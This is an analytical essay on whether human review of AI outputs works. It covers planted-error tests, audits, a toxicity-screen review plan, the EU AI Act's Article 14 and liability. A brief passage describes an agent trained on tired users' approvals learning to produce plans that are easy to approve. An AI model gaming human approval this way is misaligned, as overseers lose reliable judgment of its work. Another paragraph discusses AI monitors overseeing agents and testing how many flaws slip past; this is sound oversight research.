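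Planting errors measures reviewers' catch rate directly. Many airports project pictures of weapons and other forbidden items onto X-ray images of real bags, record whether the screener spots them, and tell her immediately. Screeners therefore see threats more often, which should also counter the tendency to miss rare targets. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend pooling results before judging a screener. If she spots 8 of 10 planted items, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent.

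Makers of injectable medicines test their inspectors too, but in a separate exam. *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)* says that inspectors requalify each year on samples from the manufacturer's library of defects, in conditions that allow for fatigue and long inspection times. A companion page on machines that inspect vials, *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)*, warns that qualification shows performance only at the time of the test. The same applies to people, who may look harder during an exam than during routine work. Planting errors in daily work avoids this problem, as long as somebody removes them before they can affect a patient or a project.

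The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents noticed 91 percent of explicit tool errors but only 59 percent of wrong values that looked plausible. Planted errors should also include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71, and together they found 93. Litvak had created the seven they all missed by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not count false alarms, which pooling the systems' findings would probably increase.

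Workload limits are common, but there is little evidence for any particular limit. The EU lets baggage screeners examine images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over a session. An earlier version of the EU rules for sterile medicines, quoted in PDA Letter, gave vial inspectors "frequent breaks" but did not specify how often. A company can at least match referrals to the hours available. At six minutes each, 2,000 referrals take 200 hours. If reviewers have only 100 hours, the company should let cases wait or refer fewer of them rather than halve the time per case. Participants in the coding-agent study spent less time on the tasks where they missed a defect.

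Reviewers also need the original data, which the doctors checking Utah's prescription renewals lacked. Reviewers have a reason to read the data if they are asked to judge it before they see the AI's answer.

#### Auditing the cases nobody reviewed

Of these checks, only a random audit of accepted answers can find the 210 unseen errors. If a share *p* of the accepted answers is wrong, the company must audit about 3 ÷ *p* of them for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error (the rule of three). With 210 errors in 8,000 answers, that is about 114 answers, or twice as many if the auditors notice only half the errors.

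Measuring the error rate takes more work than finding one error. To estimate a rate of 2.6 percent to within one percentage point, the company would have to audit about 980 answers. The auditors should determine the correct answers independently, from a laboratory test or the original record.

An audit can still miss a fault confined to one small group, like the packaging site where a classification tool had underrated serious incidents, so somebody should also compare results across sites, chemical families and months. A team that compares 50 chemical families and investigates any result that would occur by chance at most 5 percent of the time should expect two or three false alarms. Each alarm should lead to an audit of that family before anyone concludes that the model is at fault.

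### Testing whether reviewers can review

In July 2026, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, proposed that organisations stop treating the presence of a reviewer as evidence of control and run "explicit tests of reviewing power" instead. They use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer has no practical ability to judge independently. Their proposal asks an organisation to:

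- set a minimum amount of review time for safety-critical decisions
- give reviewers the primary evidence and the model's history
- define how reviewers override the system or escalate a case, in a way it can measure
- name a person responsible for the safety of the whole system
- state in advance which failures will stop its use.

It would then track review time per case, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and how often they override or escalate. The paper is a perspective piece with no new data, so it does not show that organisations that do this have fewer accidents.

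Planting known errors is most useful when approval records are ambiguous. As Kasneci and Kasneci point out, a reviewer who approves nearly everything may be reviewing a very good system or may not be checking. Suppose two reviewers each approve 98 percent of outputs, but one catches 45 of 50 planted errors and the other catches 10. The company then has more reason to trust the first reviewer's approvals.

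*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI developers, whose AI monitors now do most of the checking of their own agents. Less than 0.01 percent of agent activity reaches a dedicated human safety reviewer, according to the paper. It suggests planting flaws and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers, and how long it takes to flag, review and fix the rest. Testing the whole chain matters because reviewers see only what the monitors flag. If monitors flag 90 percent of flaws and reviewers recognise 80 percent of those, 28 percent still get through. The paper reports that no company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

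### A review plan for a toxicity screen

Suppose a drug company uses a model to predict which compounds will poison liver cells, before choosing candidates for animal studies. The figures here are invented. In a batch of 10,000 compounds, 2,000 are toxic. The model has 93 percent sensitivity and specificity, so it clears 140 toxic compounds and rejects 560 safe ones.

The model makes predictions only for the 10,000 compounds that resemble those used to calibrate it. Any others go straight to a cell test, because a reviewer would lack data on them too. A person reviews the 2,000 compounds with the least certain predictions.

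Four toxicologists share the referrals, and none of them works on the project the compounds are for. For each compound, the reviewer sees its structure and the original test results for the most similar compounds, and records a judgment before seeing the model's prediction. The reviewer can clear the compound, reject it or order a cell test. At six minutes per compound and two hours of review a day, they finish in 25 working days.

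If the referrals contain 70 percent of each kind of error and the toxicologists catch 80 percent of those, the number of toxic compounds cleared falls from 140 to 62, and the number of safe compounds rejected falls from 560 to 246. These figures don't include any correct predictions the toxicologists overturn.

The company adds 200 compounds with known results to the referrals. Of these, 100 are real mistakes the model made in the past, and 100 are compounds it got right, which show how often reviewers overturn correct answers. The company also runs the cell test on 450 compounds chosen at random from those the model cleared without review. If there are 6,300 such compounds and 42 are toxic, this audit should find about three. The company audits 100 rejected compounds as well, to look for good candidates it is throwing away. Every month, someone outside the review team compares these results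 by chemical family.

**What stops use.** The head of toxicology must suspend the screen if either main check fails:

| Check | Expected result | Stop if | Chance of stopping needlessly | Chance of detecting a serious decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 audited clearances | 3 toxic | 9 or more are toxic | 0.4% | Over 90%, if 3% of clearances are now toxic |
| 100 planted errors | 80 caught | Fewer than 70 are caught | 0.6% | About 98%, if reviewers now catch only 60% |

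The audit is less likely to catch a smaller decline. If the share of toxic compounds among these clearances tripled to 2 percent, the audit would stop the screen only slightly more than half the time, so the company should also add up the results of successive batches.

Updating the model also suspends the screen until the new version passes the same checks. During a suspension, every compound gets the cell test, including those the model has cleared since it last passed an audit.

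The plan allows for 62 missed toxic compounds because they must still go through animal studies before any volunteer takes them. These limits would be far too loose if the company used the model's predictions to justify skipping some of those studies.

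## Should the law require a human in the loop?

The law should require human approval of each output where a single error can do serious harm and the reviewer has a real chance of catching it. Requiring approval for all AI would be too easy to satisfy with a signature. A better general rule would require whoever uses a system to show that the whole process, including any reviewer, is safe enough for its purpose. The European Union's law partly does this.

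### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but many of its duties do not apply yet. Article 14 covers human oversight of *high-risk* systems. Some of these work in listed fields such as hiring, education and migration. Others are part of products that safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

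- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve an output before it takes effect. Human-on-the-loop oversight may be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

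The clause on automation bias only requires the developer to enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency, and awareness gives little protection. In the Pakistani trial, doctors who were offered faulty advice did worse despite their AI training. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also notes how hard it is to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer recognises her own bias. An inspector could more easily measure how many planted errors an overseer catches.

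Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces on camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. They may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

A second verifier helps less when both people tend to make the same errors. Suppose each verifier wrongly confirms 20 of 100 false matches. Both will confirm 4 of them if their errors are independent, but 12 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they compare the same two blurred photographs. Lawmakers can also waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

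The duties for listed fields were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them a week before that date:

| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| In a listed field, such as hiring or biometrics | From 2 December 2027 |
| In a product that safety law already regulates | From 2 August 2028 |
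| On the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly after that date |
| Intended for public authorities, even if already in use | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

According to the amendment, the technical standards for complying with the Act were late, as were the national bodies needed to enforce it. Its rule for older systems gives companies a reason not to make major improvements. For example, a company that starts selling a hiring system in November 2027 can avoid Article 14 for as long as it leaves the design largely alone. The amendment also softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

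### The case for a general duty

One reason for a general duty of human review is that somebody must answer for harm. If a dosing system injures a patient, a named reviewer can explain why the hospital gave that dose. However, the law can provide this accountability by making the hospital or the developer responsible for the injury, without requiring anyone to approve each dose.

Another reason is that people have information the system lacks. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, criticise human review of general-purpose AI but think it can work for narrow tools. A narrow tool gives a score of known accuracy, and a police officer decides whether the score makes sense given what else she knows about the case. This is a good argument for review wherever the reviewer has such information. The doctors checking Utah's prescription renewals mostly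 had only what the AI had collected, so a useful law would specify what the reviewer must see as well as requiring her approval.

A review duty might also slow the use of unproven systems. Relins and Birks point out that narrow AI used to spread slowly because each tool needed its own data and specialists, while a new use of a general-purpose model takes only a prompt. A duty to review would add staff time. If an organisation produces a million outputs a year and each review takes two minutes, it needs about 33,000 hours, or some 20 full-time reviewers.

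But reviewing a proven system would cost just as much as reviewing an unproven one. The organisation could also cut the bill by hurrying its reviewers. At ten seconds per output, two people could approve all million outputs. If lawmakers want to hold back unproven systems, they should require proof that the systems work.

### When review protects the system

Requiring human review may even speed up the spread of bad systems. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people generally cannot do the oversight the policies require, and that the promise of oversight then makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable. One of his examples is the 2016 case of Eric Loomis, in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a secret commercial formula's estimate of whether a defendant would offend again. The court relied on judges to use their discretion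 and required a written warning about the formula's limits. But judges who cannot see how the formula calculates a score have little chance of recognizing a wrong one.

Green wants *institutional oversight* instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would have to review and approve those justifications through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

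Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it adds human oversight to other safety requirements instead of replacing them, and particularly targets risks that persist despite them. This answers part of Green's criticism, but Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a reviewer who catches almost nothing could still make a system look safe. Green's first stage would address this. His second stage is better suited to a government deciding how to treat its citizens than to a hospital buying dosing software, where a specialist regulator could judge the evidence.

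Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft Act, proposed using human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the given case. This rule needs an addition for unproven systems. If a hospital has no evidence that either its dosing system or its pharmacists' review of it works, removing the review would leave patients with an unproven system and no check on it. The hospital should keep the system out of routine use until it has evidence that one or the other works.

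Even if review makes a system safer, it can put the blame on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, introduced that term for such a person. Elish's main historical example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania:

1. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed.
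2. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed, so cooling water drained away.
3. The control room had no direct indicator of one critical water level. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full.
4. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but managers had ignored earlier trouble with the clogged filters, and designers had built a control room that gave misleading information. Newspapers still blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

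Elish also discusses the safety driver in Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe. Investigators found fault with both the driver and Uber, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Elish chose her accidents to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how often operators take undeserved blame. Her argument is also compatible with human review if the law holds people responsible only for what they could control. A pharmacist, for example, could be answerable only for errors she had the data, time and authority to catch. Without such a rule, a developer could protect itself by writing demanding instructions. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that how closely a person followed the oversight instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. If the instructions tell users to verify every statement,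 almost any user who missed an error will have broken them.

### When there is too much to review

Relins and Birks, in a preprint not yet peer reviewed, argue that human review of general-purpose AI often defeats its own purpose. When a language model summarises evidence or writes an assessment, it does the analyst's job. To find an error, the reviewer has to know the right analysis already or work it out herself, which repeats the work the model was supposed to save her. If she does neither, she has not really checked the output. The time saved therefore depends on relaxing the review that was supposed to make the model safe.

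How much time an AI summary saves under human review depends on the kind of error the reviewer must catch. Suppose an officer needs 60 minutes to summarise a case file, 40 of them for reading. If an AI summary cites a page for each statement, she can check the citations in 10 minutes and save 50. She will catch many invented or distorted statements, but she will not learn that the summary left out a witness. To find omissions she has to read the file, so she saves at most 20 minutes. Human review can therefore still save some time, but much of the promised saving may come from not checking for omissions.

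Relins and Birks want police forces to prefer narrow tools and to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks. They doubt that anyone can measure the accuracy of open-ended text, which is too pessimistic for tasks with definite answers. The pharmacology benchmark described earlier graded general-purpose models on 100 tasks, and a police force could similarly test how often a model gets the date, place and suspect of a burglary right. It is much harder to score whether a ten-page assessment gives a fair picture of a family, so the case for a pause is stronger there.

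Agents make the problem worse because their steps take effect before the work is finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes users who get so many permission requests that they stop reading them, which the paper calls approval fatigue. If an agent acts every ten seconds and a proper check takes a minute, checking every action requires six reviewers. The paper mainly argues that overseeing an agent weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts.

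Users' approvals can also be misleading training data. If developers train an agent on them, a tired user's click counts as a success, and the agent may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve. A law that required a click for every action would create more of this bad data.

The paper rejects the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives users results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a long plan is still unfolding. It recommends several better arrangements. In one, an agent completes a logical unit of work and presents it for review as a batch. If 360 actions an hour become 12 batches that take four minutes each to review, one reviewer can just keep up. Batch review works only for actions that someone can undo. Deleting records or ordering a drug for a patient still needs approval first,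 so the law should distinguish between reversible and irreversible actions.

### Three legal designs

A law could require review of every output, or only in proportion to the risk and the system's record. It could also let a regulator approve the system and then monitor it in use. To compare them, suppose an AI system makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, and 60 of these are among the 1,000 outputs in which it has the least confidence. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors they see and spoil 2 percent of the correct answers:

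| Legal design | Outputs reviewed in advance | AI errors left | Correct answers spoiled | Total errors | Harm if an AI error is ten times as bad as a spoiled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every output | 10,000 | 20 | 198 | 218 | 398 |
| Review the riskiest tenth | 1,000 | 52 | 19 | 71 | 539 |
| Approve, then monitor | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |

Proportionate review leaves the fewest errors overall. But if missing an AI error does ten times as much harm as changing a correct answer to a wrong one, reviewing everything does the least harm. The best design therefore depends on the use, even with the same system and reviewers.

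The designs also put different people at legal risk. Who finally pays depends on national law and contracts, so the discussion below is about who should be held responsible for harm.

The law could require a person to review every output, as FDA does when it demands that a quality expert clear any AI output in drug manufacturing. Compliance is easy to check, and the rule suits small numbers of important documents. It also leaves the reviewer and her employer most exposed to liability, because she made the final decision and the developer can argue that it caused the harm. A fair law would hold her responsible for carelessness, her employer for giving her too little time or information, and the developer for an error rate higher than it claimed.

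The law could require review in proportion to a system's risk and proven reliability. Article 14 and Europe's draft annex on AI in drug manufacturing both tend toward this approach. Someone has to decide which outputs are risky, and Relins and Birks warn that an output's risk can change after the system has produced it. An AI summary of a police incident may seem like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child is in danger. They suggest treating all of policing as high-stakes. It might be more workable to tie the duty to review to the decision, so that a supervisor must check the original record before relying on a summary for something serious.

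Under this design, the organisation that decided which outputs to leave unreviewed should be liable for any harm those outputs cause. It saved money by skipping the review, and there is no reviewer to blame. It could recover some of the cost from the developer if it relied on false reliability figures.

Regulators already approve medicines and the autonomous eye test before use and monitor them afterwards. This lets them examine thousands of cases before approval and look for patterns later. But monitoring comes too late for the first people harmed, and it works only if someone collects the outcomes. The European Commission still has to publish guidance on how to monitor AI systems already on the market, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

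The developer should bear most of the liability here, because no user decided the individual case. A hospital should be liable if it used the system on patients outside the approved group or ignored warnings. Regulatory approval should not shield the developer, because regulators rely heavily on evidence that developers supply. Utah took a similar view when it proposed deleting the clause in which Doctronic disclaims liability for malpractice.

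### When to remove a review duty

Human review can reduce a system's errors even when the reviewers make more errors than the system does. A doctor who is wrong 5 percent of the time can improve a system that is wrong 1 percent of the time if she catches some of its errors and almost never changes a right answer. Regulators should therefore compare the system's error rate with and without review, to see whether the system now makes so few errors that reviewers introduce more than they correct.

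Trials of removing human review can start without adding risk. Reviewers still check every output before it is used, while the company records what would have happened without them. Experts then establish the right answers for a random sample, using laboratory tests or patients' later records. Measuring how often reviewers agree with the system, as Utah did, is not enough. The results must also hold for rare groups and unfamiliar cases.

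If human review appears to add nothing, a randomised trial can test this by letting some outputs skip it. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 patients suffer serious harm with review, and the regulator wants to rule out an increase of more than 1 in 1,000 without it. If review makes no difference, the trial needs about 31,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out such an increase. A service with 10,000 patients a month could finish in just over six months, while one with 1,000 a month would need more than five years. The smaller service may have to keep its reviewers or pool its results with others.

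If a trial finds that human reviewers add little to an AI system's performance, the regulator must find out why before it drops the requirement for human review. The system may be excellent, or the company may be giving each reviewer 300 cases a day and no access to the original data. If poor results were enough to end the requirement, a company could escape it by running its reviews badly. The trial should therefore use reviewers with adequate time, training and information.

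Evidence that the system is usually right does not help a patient who has been refused treatment and wants someone to explain or reconsider the decision. The law could drop routine human review and still give people a right to ask for it.

Any exemption should cover one version of the system and one use, and should state in advance which results would bring review back. Random audits should continue. Relins and Birks warn that organisations find it hard to give up a technology once they have spent the money, promised the savings and let their staff become dependent on it. A hospital that dismisses its reviewers could not restore review quickly even if the regulator ordered it to, so the exemption should require hospitals to keep enough trained reviewers.
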